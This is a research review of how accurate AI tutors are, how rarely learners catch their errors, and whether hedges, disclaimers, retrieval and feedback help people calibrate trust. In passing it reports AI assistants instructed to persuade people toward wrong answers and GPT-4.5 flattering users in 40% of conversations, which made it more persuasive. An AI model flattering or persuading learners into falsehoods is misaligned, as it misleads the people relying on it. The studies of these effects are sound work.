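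Learners also have trouble finding out how reliable the tutor is, which they need to know before they can discount its confidence. If 10 of the last 100 answers were wrong and a learner noticed 15% of the errors, she will have counted one or two and will conclude that the tutor is right 98% or 99% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. This fits Yi and colleagues' finding that, compared with the control group, students who had access to GPT-4o became less worried about inaccurate answers over the session. A teacher could estimate the true figure by marking a sample of the tutor's answers, and learners could use it without knowing the subject.

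Even when learners notice a tutor's error, their opinion of the tutor may not change much. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) studied computer science students working with tutors they believed to be human or AI. Noticing a mistake lowered their ratings of the tutor, but they usually explained the mistake away or played it down, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it. One student did not realize that the AI tutor had accepted a wrong answer until it showed model answers, and called the mistake expected.

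### How often tutors make mistakes

Li and colleagues chose how many errors to plant, so their study does not show how often learners would encounter such errors in practice. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, counted the errors GPT-4 made in a real course. In January 2024, 70 students in an introductory statistics course at the University of Munich took a mock exam online. GPT-4 then wrote feedback on each answer, using a prompt that included the question, the student's answer, the marking guidelines and the lecturers' correct solution.

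Of the 2,389 feedback texts, 167 (7.0%) contained at least one error. The researchers counted as an error anything that might mislead a first-term student, so some of the errors were small. The average student received two or three texts with errors in one sitting.

| Student's answer | Feedback texts | With errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,151 | 30 | 2.6% |
| Incorrect | 1,238 | 137 | 11.1% |

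Feedback on incorrect answers was about four times as likely to contain an error as feedback on correct ones. The students who had just shown that they did not know the answer, and so most needed an explanation, therefore received the least reliable feedback.

The errors were also concentrated in a few questions. Thirteen of the 38 questions produced none, and two together produced 64. One of the two asked for quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the data. GPT-4 used a table from earlier in the exam instead of the newer one it needed, and gave almost half of the students wrong feedback. The other question used a variable coded 1 or 0 for whether a household had any children, and GPT-4 treated it as the number of children.

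Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students can easily spot from errors that teach them a wrong idea without their noticing. GPT-4 told ten students that the answer 0.3021 euros was wrong because the correct answer was 30 cents, an error most students would recognize. But an explanation that treats an ordered scale as a set of unordered categories sounds reasonable to a beginner. In a survey after the course, 93% of respondents rated the feedback as rather or very useful, but the researchers did not measure what students learned from it.

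This GPT-4 version dates from 2023, but its prompt contained the solution, so the problem was not a lack of information. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports a similar weakness in mathematics, where models failed to locate mistakes in students' work even when given the correct solution.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports far fewer errors in a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. When a pupil in the tutoring group got a mathematics question wrong, a chat opened with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Human tutors read every message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

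The tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts with no changes or with changes of one or two characters, often to an emoji. When they later reviewed the drafts they had edited or rewritten, they found five factual errors, or 0.14% of all drafts. This figure leaves out any errors in drafts they had approved unchanged.

Pupils taught by LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision answered the first question of the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils with a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those given a written hint. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points. The trial had no group that used LearnLM unsupervised, so it does not show how well pupils would have done with its uncorrected drafts.

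The gap between 7.0% and 0.14% is partly due to the systems' different tasks. GPT-4 had to explain in full why an answer was right or wrong. LearnLM was instructed to ask short guiding questions without revealing the answer, and a question such as "What made you choose that?" can hardly contain a factual error. The platform also gave LearnLM the misconception behind the pupil's wrong choice, so LearnLM did not have to identify it.

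AI tutors working on less structured tasks have made more errors than LearnLM. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), young learners programmed in Scratch, a visual language for children, with help from Google's Gemini and no supervising tutor. Gemini pointed to the wrong place in 14.5% of one set of replies and 7.0% of another, for instance by saying that a correct block was wrong. Error rates also vary by subject. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, described a 2024 study in which ChatGPT's error rate was 29% in statistics and 27% in college algebra. When the researchers took the most common of several answers, the rates fell to 13% and 2%. Newer models make fewer such errors. When Yi and colleagues gave their game theory questions to ten models released between 2024 and 2026, accuracy on the medium and hard questions rose clearly as the models became more capable.

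### Rare errors and practice at spotting them

A tutor that makes fewer errors does less harm, but it also gives learners fewer chances to learn what an error looks like. If a learner receives $N$ answers, the expected numbers of errors that she catches and accepts are

$$\text{caught} = N e d \qquad \text{accepted} = N e (1-d)$$

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 answers, using the assumption that learners catch 15% of errors in every case. That rate is a guess for every case except the statistics lesson. The 1% row is invented for comparison.

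| Error rate | Errors | Caught | Accepted | Answers per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0% (Munich exam) | 70 | 10.5 | 59.5 | 95 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 667 |
| 0.14% (LearnLM drafts) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | about 4,800 |

A learner who reads 50 answers a week would catch an error about every two weeks at the Munich rate, but would need nearly two years to catch one at the LearnLM rate. People have little reason to stay alert when a tutor is nearly always right, though they may soon stop trusting an assistant that is always wrong.

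Lower error rates are still better overall. Even if learners with the 1% tutor caught no errors, they would accept 10 wrong answers in 1,000. Learners with the 7% tutor would have to catch 60 of its 70 errors, or 86%, to do as well, and no group in these studies came close to that. However, learners who have had no practice catching errors are more likely to believe each one that remains.

A learner who stops checking such a tutor may be acting sensibly. If, as before, she saves one minute by not checking a right answer, then at the Munich error rate checking every answer is worthwhile only if a mistake would be worse for her than losing about 13 minutes. At the LearnLM rate, a mistake would have to be worse than losing about 12 hours. A misconception that she carries into an exam could well be worse than losing 13 minutes, but few would be as bad as losing 12 hours.

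But an average error rate can hide a much higher rate on a particular question. Nearly half of the feedback on the Munich quartile question was wrong, so a learner who accepts it unchecked loses about 1.5 minutes on average, even if a mistake wastes only four minutes of her time. Stated confidence would be most useful on such questions, if it were lower there. A tutor that gave the same high confidence throughout the exam could be only slightly overconfident on average and still mislead half of the class on one question.

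Teachers can give students practice at spotting errors by planting some. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students designed and tested their own chatbots. If a separate model rated a student's design as unclear or too vague, the system rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but materially wrong. The interface gave no sign of this, and students could not turn it off. The aim was to show students plausible mistakes, because they can hardly learn to recognise errors they have never seen. Learners in the statistics lesson reported only about 15% of the planted errors, which suggests that a teacher should point out any that students miss, or they may go on believing them.

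Expert supervisors have the knowledge that learners lack, but the rarity of errors is still a problem. The LearnLM trial had 17 supervising tutors and only five known factual errors, so most of the tutors probably never caught one. They still had reason to read closely because they often changed a message's pace or tone. If a later system needed fewer such changes, its supervisors might start approving messages without reading them properly.

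Stevens News reports that Tiffany Li, the lead researcher on the statistics lesson, also suggested that teachers could keep chatbots away from students who are new to a concept and introduce them later, for example when students revise for a test. By then students would know enough to notice some of the errors. But they would not have the chatbot when they most need help, and the study did not test whether this trade-off is worthwhile.

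### What a textbook changes

Retrieval seems a natural remedy for wrong answers, because a tutor that draws on a trusted textbook has less need to rely on its memory. Henkel, Levonian and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, tested this with 51 real questions from middle-school students about mathematical facts and concepts. For each question, the system found one section of an open prealgebra textbook. GPT-3.5 then wrote one answer without seeing the section, one that could use it if relevant, and one that had to refer to it. Nine educators and designers of education technology ranked the answers and judged how closely each followed the section.

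The raters liked the second kind of answer best. Those answers were not reliably more grounded than answers written without the textbook, so the raters must have preferred them for some other reason. The third kind was the most grounded, but the raters liked it no better than answers written without the textbook.

The data do not support poor retrieval as an explanation for this result. Only a third of the retrieved sections were at least partly relevant to the question, although 71% were on the right topic, and a model that has to refer to an unhelpful section will probably write an awkward answer. But Henkel and colleagues found no significant link between a section's relevance and the ranking of the answers. Another possible explanation is that a textbook's wording does not suit a 13-year-old who has just failed to follow it.

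The study measured what adults preferred, not whether the answers were correct or what students learned from them. *Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning* (Levonian, Henkel and colleagues, 2025) reports the same work and a trial with more than 8,000 students who used Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp. Students in the trial talked with GPT-3.5 about the value of practice and effort, so the trial is not evidence about answers based on a textbook.

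Levonian and colleagues warn that small errors may leave lasting misconceptions, and give the example of a model that confuses $2\pi r$, the circumference of a circle, with $\pi r^2$, its area. A learner who does not know the difference can't find this error by thinking about the answer. If the tutor shows her the textbook's formula beside its own, she can see that they differ without knowing why. Retrieval can therefore let learners check an answer by reading carefully instead of relying on knowledge of the subject.

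The learners in the statistics lesson had a textbook and still reported few errors, so access to one is not enough by itself. To catch an error, they had to suspect the answer, find the right page and understand it. A tutor that displayed the relevant lines would save them the first two steps, but only when the retriever had found a relevant section. The Munich exam also shows that a model can have the correct solution in its prompt and still explain it wrongly.

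When the section of the book is on the right topic but lacks the answer, the tutor may sound more certain than it would without the section, as the models in the NOVA experiment did. Answers that follow the book closely are easier for learners to check against the page, but raters preferred looser ones, so a designer who goes by people's preferences will choose a looser answer.

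## A tutor that always says it may be wrong

A designer may know that an AI tutor makes mistakes without knowing which answers contain them. The designer's easiest option is to have the tutor hedge every answer or to display a general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Neither requires measuring the model's confidence. Both may make the tutor seem less certain without changing its accuracy.

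Li and colleagues followed up their statistics lesson, in which learners had reported only about 15% of a chatbot's errors, by testing two changes to a chatbot that taught a STEM subject. One change was to express uncertainty in every answer, and the other was to write shorter answers. The study was again quasi-experimental, and the researchers estimated the effects with Bayesian causal inference, which combines the data with explicit assumptions about what influences what.

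Learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot always hedged, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Shorter answers helped them detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to use other resources more.

A learner who rejects a wrong answer avoids a mistake but still has to find the right answer. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make the hedge more credible and keep learners engaged even if they stop using the chatbot. This suggests that some learners used the chatbot less because of the constant hedging, which would protect them from its errors but also deprive them of its correct explanations.

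### What a learner can infer from a constant hedge

Suppose a tutor gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and a learner has time to check 20. If the tutor hedges every answer, she has no reason to check one over another, so on average her 20 checks find two of the ten errors. If the tutor hedges only 20 doubtful answers, and these include eight of the errors, checking the hedged answers finds all eight.

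Bayes' rule shows how much a hedge should change her mind:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{hedge})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{hedge})} = \frac{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}$$

When the tutor hedges every answer, the first fraction on the right is 1/1, and the odds that an answer is wrong stay at 10 to 90. The selective tutor hedges 8 of its 10 wrong answers and 12 of its 90 right ones, so the fraction is 6 and the odds for a hedged answer rise to 60 to 90. A hedged answer therefore has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with 2.5% for an answer without a hedge. Hedging every answer gives an AUROC of 0.5, as any constant confidence does.

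The next table uses the times from the first section, where the learner saves one minute by not checking a right answer and loses four minutes by accepting a wrong one.

| Hedges | Answers she checks | Wrong answers accepted | Minutes saved compared with checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 50 |
| On every answer | 20 at random | 8 | 40 |
| On 20 doubtful answers | The 20 hedged ones | 2 | 70 |

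The constant hedge leaves her worse off than no hedge. This tutor's accuracy of 90% exceeds her threshold of 80%, so random checking takes more time than it saves. If the tutor were right only 60% of the time, each random check would save her a minute on average, or 20 minutes over the 20 checks. A constant hedge that lowers trust in right and wrong answers equally therefore helps only if the tutor's overall accuracy is below the learner's threshold.

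A constant hedge can still correct a learner's overall view of the tutor. If she misses most of its errors, she will overrate it, and the hedge may lower her estimate. But she can't tell from "I may be wrong" how far to lower it. One sentence at the start, such as "about one answer in ten contains a mistake", would give her the error rate.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) offers some evidence that people with more general trust in a chatbot are less accurate when its answer is wrong and more accurate when its answer is right. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if trust leads people to agree with a chatbot whatever it answers. People who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was wrong.

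### A disclaimer on a tutor that gave poor advice

An earlier classroom experiment shows the effect of a blanket warning when a tutor performs badly. *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) studied 199 students working on an assignment for bonus marks in an upper-year databases course at a Canadian university. The first question had five options, any number of which could be right. Students answered it on their own, and then could revise their answer with help from a GPT-4-based tutor.

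The researchers randomly assigned some students a tutor that ended each reply with a disclaimer, such as a reminder to double-check the analysis. They also randomly assigned each student one of three texts to read before opening the tutor: the full instructions they had given GPT-4, a short summary of the tutor's goals and restrictions, or an unrelated passage.

GPT-4 did poorly on the question. One of the options was "None of these", and students tended to ask whether a particular option was correct, which Bo, Kumar and colleagues think made the model more likely to agree. After revising, students scored an average of 0.10 marks lower on the one-mark question, but their confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale.

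| Average per student | With disclaimer | Without disclaimer | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in mark | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Options changed in the answer | 1.04 | 1.26 | 0.19 |
| Change in confidence in the topic (seven-point scale) | −0.44 | −0.72 | 0.24 |
| Words per message to the tutor | 26.0 | 22.0 | 0.03 |

Students with the disclaimer lost fewer marks, but the difference could be due to chance. They also wrote longer messages, perhaps because they explained their thinking more, so the disclaimer does not seem to have made them less engaged.

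The paper gives no separate result for students who received correct advice, so it cannot show whether the disclaimer led anyone to reject a correct answer. When a tutor lowers students' marks, almost anything that makes the students warier is likely to help. These students were also wary before they used the tutor, rating their trust in the accuracy and reliability of chatbots at an average of 3.15 out of 7.

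Neither text about the tutor protected students' marks. Students who read the full instructions gained less confidence than those who read the unrelated passage, and were less likely to paste the assignment question straight into the chat. Both texts also made students expect more help from the tutor, and their opinion of it then fell further. Knowing what a tutor is for does not help a student judge how often it is wrong. Students asked for that information and suggested accuracy statistics, textbook references and a percentage with each answer.

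### What warnings do to right advice

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to solve two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. People answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was good or bad at random, and answered again. One group saw plain advice. The others saw advice with a fixed disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or in a form that implied the answer without stating it.

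All three changes could reduce overreliance, but they generally also made people less willing to follow good advice. Only the disclaimer improved people's decisions about when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions. The experiment therefore found the harm predicted in the invented example, though that harm does not always outweigh the benefit.

Highlighting is a selective form of hedging, but it had the smallest effect on reliance, and people rated it poorly. It marked the words GPT-4o had given low probabilities. A model may split its probability between two synonyms even when its confidence in the answer is high, and a reader cannot easily tell this from the highlighting. A tutor that hedges selectively should therefore attach the hedge to the claim the learner will use, such as a formula or a date.

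A warning can also make learners ask for more help. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) tested a warning on a tutor that made no mistakes. At a school in Tokyo, 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 practised systems of linear equations with a cartoon fox called Maddox, whose hints followed fixed rules and did not come from a language model. All the pupils saw a pop-up message three times, telling them to read the hints carefully. For some, the message also said that Maddox could make mistakes.

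The warned pupils asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. The two groups did not differ reliably in error rate or time spent. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warned pupils may have doubted the hints and wanted clarification, or become less sure of themselves. The study does not report what pupils learned, because class cancellations kept many from taking the final test.

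This is the opposite of avoiding the tutor. Pupils in a lesson may have had no easier source of help than Maddox, whereas an adult studying online can close the chatbot and search elsewhere. The pop-up was also separate from the hints, so pupils did not see a new warning each time they asked for a hint.

Other people seem to ignore warnings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), cites an experiment in which medical students used ChatGPT to reach a diagnosis. The standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not detectably change how far the students followed its advice. Across the studies in the review, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects.

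### A robot that sounded unsure

In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) varied how certain a teaching robot appeared to 40 Swedish high-school students. The robot, a talking head with a projected face, discussed eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with each student. The student chose an answer, heard the robot's answer and four arguments for it, and then chose again. The robot followed a script and did not use a language model.

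On four of the questions, the robot sounded certain, neutral or unsure. To sound unsure, it used phrases such as "I might be wrong", spoke more slowly, paused, and half closed its eyes. Students who at first disagreed with the robot switched to its answer in 94.4% of cases when it sounded certain, 82.6% when it sounded neutral and 71.4% when it sounded unsure.

The robot was right on all four of these questions, so a student who resisted it kept a wrong answer. Sounding unsure therefore did harm here, though perhaps not much. The percentages represent 17 of 18 disagreements, 19 of 23 and 10 of 14. The difference between certain and unsure is clear in the researchers' statistical model, which allows for students' ability and the difficulty of the questions (p = 0.001), but not in a simple comparison of 17 of 18 with 10 of 14 (p = 0.14, Fisher's exact test).

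The robot argued for the wrong answer on two other questions, the easiest of the eight. It always sounded neutral on these, so the experiment cannot show whether sounding unsure would have protected students from the errors. In 34 of the 45 cases where a student started with the right answer, the robot talked them out of it. Only one of the 40 students ended with the right answer to both questions.

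Students may have stayed wary after hearing the robot sound unsure. The share of right answers on these two questions fell by 29 points among students who had just heard it sound unsure and by 58 points among those who had just heard it sound certain, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, hedging some answers makes students warier of the rest, as first-person hedges may have done in the medical search experiment. When the tutor doesn't hedge, that wariness could help students catch its errors, but it could also lead them to reject its right answers.

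González-Oliveras and colleagues recommend that robots hedge selectively, showing less certainty when their information may be unreliable. However, their experiment did not match the robot's certainty to its accuracy.

### Shorter answers

Shorter answers, unlike a constant hedge, are not designed to lower trust in every answer, so they may avoid some of the hedge's drawbacks. They may have helped learners in the study by Li and colleagues because a step that does not follow from the one before is easier to see in four sentences than in twenty. Noticing such a step takes careful reading more than knowledge of the subject. But a false fact, such as the wrong formula for the area of a circle, contains no faulty reasoning to notice. A learner would have to look it up, and shorter answers did not make learners more likely to do so.

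Designers can control the length and pace of answers through instructions to the model. *EduWild* (2026) tested this with ten teacher-made chatbots. American college students, playing each chatbot's intended user, talked to either the original or a version with extra instructions. One instruction was to keep the amount of information manageable and spread broad tasks over several turns. The prevalence of cognitive overload, meaning that learners were given too much to take in at once, fell from 39.7% to 7.6%. This measures how the chatbots behaved, so it is an inference that students also caught more errors.

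A tutor can shorten its answers too much. Shao, Carradini and colleagues analysed two years of conversations between the public and Waterbot, a chatbot about water issues. The depth of learning in a session was more closely linked to how much the chatbot wrote than to how certain or complex its language was. This may be because interested people asked questions that needed longer answers. Still, a learner who has not understood a step needs a fuller explanation, so a tutor could start with a short answer and expand it on request.

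### Blanket or selective hedging

The best argument for a blanket warning is that selective warnings require confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, and many models do not provide them. In Sánchez's test with the relevant files hidden among others, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence below 90 to only five of the 123 answers. Hedging just those five would have left about 22 errors without a hedge. A learner who assumed that unhedged answers were safe might then check less than if the tutor had never hedged. Selective hedging works only if it is based on confidence scores that someone has corrected and shown to separate right answers from wrong ones.

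Blanket warnings also help beginners in one respect, because beginners may not think to check a confident explanation. But beginners have the most to lose from ignoring right answers, because they cannot work them out themselves.

Researchers have measured some of the costs of blanket warnings better than others.

| Possible cost | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People reject right advice | Bo, Wan and Anderson measured this in adults solving puzzles and estimating quantities. The robot experiment found a similar effect in students, but the robot did not hedge every answer. |
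| Learners learn less | Li and colleagues found mixed effects of constant hedging. |
| Learners become less engaged | Li and colleagues raise this concern. Warned students wrote longer messages in the databases course, and warned pupils requested more hints in Tokyo. |
| Learners stop noticing the warning | None of these experiments measured this. |

A tutor may repeat its warning hundreds of times in a term, so the lack of evidence on whether the warning loses its effect matters. Bo, Kumar and colleagues caution that the effect of their disclaimer may wear off, and their main results come from one question in one assignment. The lessons in Tokyo took two class periods. A study of this would have to follow the same learners for weeks and test them on known errors at the start and end.

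A blanket warning is worth having if a tutor's accuracy is below the learner's threshold, while someone fixes the tutor. If the tutor is usually right, a notice at the start giving its measured error rate seems better than a hedge on every answer, although no study here compared the two.

A teacher can also warn about particular topics without using the model's stated confidence. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study of three kinds of task in which telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them find its errors and rely on it more appropriately. In the marked feedback from the Munich statistics exam, a warning on just the quartile question and the one about households with children would have appeared on roughly 5% of the feedback texts and covered 38% of the faulty ones. About half of the texts with the warning would have contained an error, compared with 7% if every text had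 carried it. The teacher would first have to check the tutor's feedback to one group of students to find the questions it handles badly, and the warning would help later students only if the tutor kept failing on the same questions.

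## People learning to discount a confidence score

People who regularly find out whether a system's answers were right can learn to discount its stated confidence without being warned. One recent experiment suggests that they can learn this within minutes, but a set of four others suggests that they hardly learn it at all unless someone shows them the right answers.

### Fifty answers with immediate feedback

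Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge an AI's answers 50 times each in a session of about nine minutes. Each time, people watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as more numerous and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They marked the AI as correct or wrong and immediately saw whether their judgement was right. They earned one cent for each correct judgement.

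Each animation secretly had equal numbers of dots in both colours, so people could do better than chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The researchers made the AI right half the time and gave each person one of four versions of it. The table shows the typical confidence in each version and the percentage of the AI's answers that people correctly judged as right or wrong.

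| Version | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Judged correctly, first 10 trials | Judged correctly, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62 | 86 |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55 | 87 |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62 | 88 |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42 | 69 |

People who saw the overconfident version of the AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% in the last ten trials. By then they also accepted 92% of its right answers, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. They ended up judging the overconfident version about as well as others judged the standard one.

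The reversed version, in which high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong, was much harder. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they correctly judged 60% or fewer of the answers in the last 20 trials. In the reversed group, 44% were non-learners, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

### Baseline trust and sensitivity

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how people turn a stated confidence $c$ into a perceived accuracy $v$, the chance they give the answer of being right. The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement. Log-odds are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. On this scale the relationship is a straight line:

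$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The intercept $b$ is baseline trust, and lowering it discounts every answer. The slope $w$ is sensitivity, or how much a difference in stated confidence matters to the person. Someone with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$ takes the AI at its word. Someone with $w = 0$ ignores the score, and a negative $w$ means that she treats high confidence as a bad sign. (Software can fit the same two numbers to answers already marked right or wrong.)

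People began with an average $b$ of 0.60 and an average $w$ of 0.69, so they took a stated 50% to mean about 65% and a stated 90% to mean close to 90%.

After each trial, the person compares the outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with what she expected. The difference $g - v$ is the prediction error, and it changes both numbers:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,(g - v) \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

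The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the size of the change, and they can differ depending on whether the AI was right or wrong on a trial.

Take someone with $b = 0.62$ and $w = 0.60$, close to the starting values in the overconfident group. The AI states 90%. Her log-odds are 0.62 + 0.60 × 2.20 = 1.94, so she gives the answer an 87% chance of being right. It is wrong, and the prediction error is −0.87. In this group, the average learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for $b$ and 0.05 for $w$, which gives

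$$b_{\text{new}} = 0.62 - 0.46 \times 0.87 = 0.22$$

$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.60 - 0.05 \times 0.87 \times 2.20 = 0.50$$

The next time the AI states 90% confidence, her log-odds that the answer is right are 0.22 + 0.50 × 2.20 = 1.32, or a probability of 79%. That is eight points lower than before the AI's one confident error. The error also lowered her estimate for answers at 50% confidence from 65% to 55%, although she has seen no error at that level. If the AI had been right instead, her estimate at 90% would have risen to about 91%.

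In the overconfident group, the average $b$ fell to about −1.9 and the average $w$ rose to about 2.8 over the 50 trials. The next table shows what these averages imply. Its last column follows from how the researchers generated the scores.

| Stated confidence | Perceived accuracy at the start | Perceived accuracy after 50 trials | Actual share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 13% | under 1% |
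| 60% | 70% | 32% | 1% |
| 70% | 76% | 62% | 26% |
| 80% | 81% | 88% | 95% |
| 90% | 87% | 99% | over 99% |

People learned to distrust the lower scores and to trust the higher ones more than before. The AI was overconfident on average, with a mean stated confidence of about 69% and an accuracy of 50%, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.99). Anyone who knew how its confidence related to its accuracy could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far less well for the models in the NOVA study.

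If a model stated 95% confidence in nearly every answer, a user could learn only how much to lower her baseline trust in it. Li and Steyvers did not test an AI whose confidence carried no information.

In the reversed group, people who learned the pattern ended with an average $w$ of −2.15, so they treated high confidence as a bad sign. The non-learners ended at 0.01, which means they had stopped treating it as a good sign but had not started treating it as a bad one. After a wrong answer, the learners changed their sensitivity about 30 times as fast. The model matched 75% of people's choices across the whole experiment, so it describes average behavior fairly well but misses much of what individuals did.

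### Five conversations with and without the right answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how reliable an AI is when it argues its case in conversation. The AI showed no confidence score, so people could learn only how much to trust it overall.

In each of the four experiments, people first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and stated how sure they were. They then discussed five of them with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half of the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the person's first answer.

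The table gives the percentage of people who switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation. It leaves out two variations, which used one-line hints and human advisers.

| Experiment | Right answers shown | Assistant always right before | Right half of the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3 | Yes | 67 | not tested | 21 |
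| 3 | No | 38 | not tested | 48 |
| 4 | Yes | 90 | 55 | not tested |

When people saw the right answer after each conversation, they more often followed the assistant with the better record. An assistant's record made no detectable difference when people didn't see the right answer. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could be due to chance.

The third experiment is the strictest test because it randomly assigned people to see the right answers or not. Its fifth question was also one that the person had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average). The assistant therefore always argued for a wrong answer there, and the 67% are people whom a previously reliable assistant persuaded to give up a right answer. They had correctly learned that the assistant was reliable, and this misled them when it made a mistake. An AI tutor that is nearly always right could mislead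 a learner in the same way.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in an assistant and lose it mainly when they see errors. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before the AI had any track record, 83% of people who disagreed with it switched to its answer. The third experiment fits this account less well, since people followed the always-right assistant more often when they saw the right answers than when they did not.

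People without feedback noticed some of the errors. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, those who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But they did not carry this doubt into the fifth conversation. In the second experiment, people rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant is unreliable. A learner who catches a tutor's mistake may therefore accept the next one just as readily.

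The assistant's arguments added to its influence. Some people in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint naming an answer, instead of having a conversation. When given feedback, 25% followed hints from a source that had always been right and 6% from one that had always been wrong. The source's record affected their reliance in much the same way as in conversation, but they relied on it far less. A tutor that explains its answers may therefore be harder to discount than one that only states them, although the explanation also gives a learner more to check.

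The assistants were told to persuade and allowed to state falsehoods, so they probably defended wrong answers more forcefully than an ordinary AI tutor would defend its mistakes. People also had no financial incentive to answer correctly. Both conditions may have made the assistants more persuasive than they would be in normal use.

The amount of feedback helps to explain why people adapted so much better in the dot experiment, where they saw 50 outcomes before the final test, compared with four here. As a rough comparison, applying the overconfident group's learning rates to four errors in a row, each at a stated confidence of 50%, lowers perceived accuracy from 65% to 40%. That is a large drop but well short of complete distrust. People in the dot experiment also had only the score to go on, whereas here they had an articulate argument to read.

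### What a search user and a learner can find out

These experiments suggest that users can discount a system's confidence if they get prompt, accurate feedback and the system's errors follow a stable pattern. How often these conditions hold outside the laboratory depends on what people ask the system.

A search user gets quick feedback on some questions. If she asks when a shop closes, she can find out that evening whether the answer was right. Advice about diet, investments or a career takes months or years to prove right or wrong, and Jones and colleagues point out that the outcome has many other causes. A failed job application is weak evidence that the chatbot's advice was bad. Some questions, such as ones about historical disputes, never get a definite answer.

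The feedback a user does get may also be a biased sample. If she looks up only the answers that seem doubtful, she will find a higher error rate than in the answers as a whole. She may then discount the confidence score too much and ignore correct answers she did not check.

Retrieval makes the pattern of errors less stable, because the right discount depends on which passages the search found, as the medical exam study suggested. A user could learn one discount for good passages and another for poor ones, but only if the system showed which passages it had used.

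Developers also replace their models. Jones and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for their first three experiments but had to switch to GPT-5 for the fourth because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. On comparable questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. Flattery was associated with greater success in persuading people, so what a user has learned about one version may not hold for the next.

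A learner working on practice problems with an answer key has an advantage over a search user, because she can use the key to check immediately and accurately whether the tutor's final answer was right. The key does not cover the tutor's hints and explanations, so she has to judge those herself, and learners in the statistics lesson reported only about 15% of the errors.

When a student misses an error, the answer looks right to her, and under the updating rule her trust rises. Suppose a tutor states 90% confidence every time and is right 60% of the time. If she notices 15% of its errors, 94% of its answers will seem right to her. With equal learning rates for right and wrong answers, her estimate of the tutor's accuracy would eventually settle at 94%, leaving her more overconfident than if she had simply believed the stated 90%.

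The pattern may also vary by topic. In the Munich statistics exam, the errors were concentrated in a few questions, so a learner who judged the tutor by its answers to the others would have had no warning of them.

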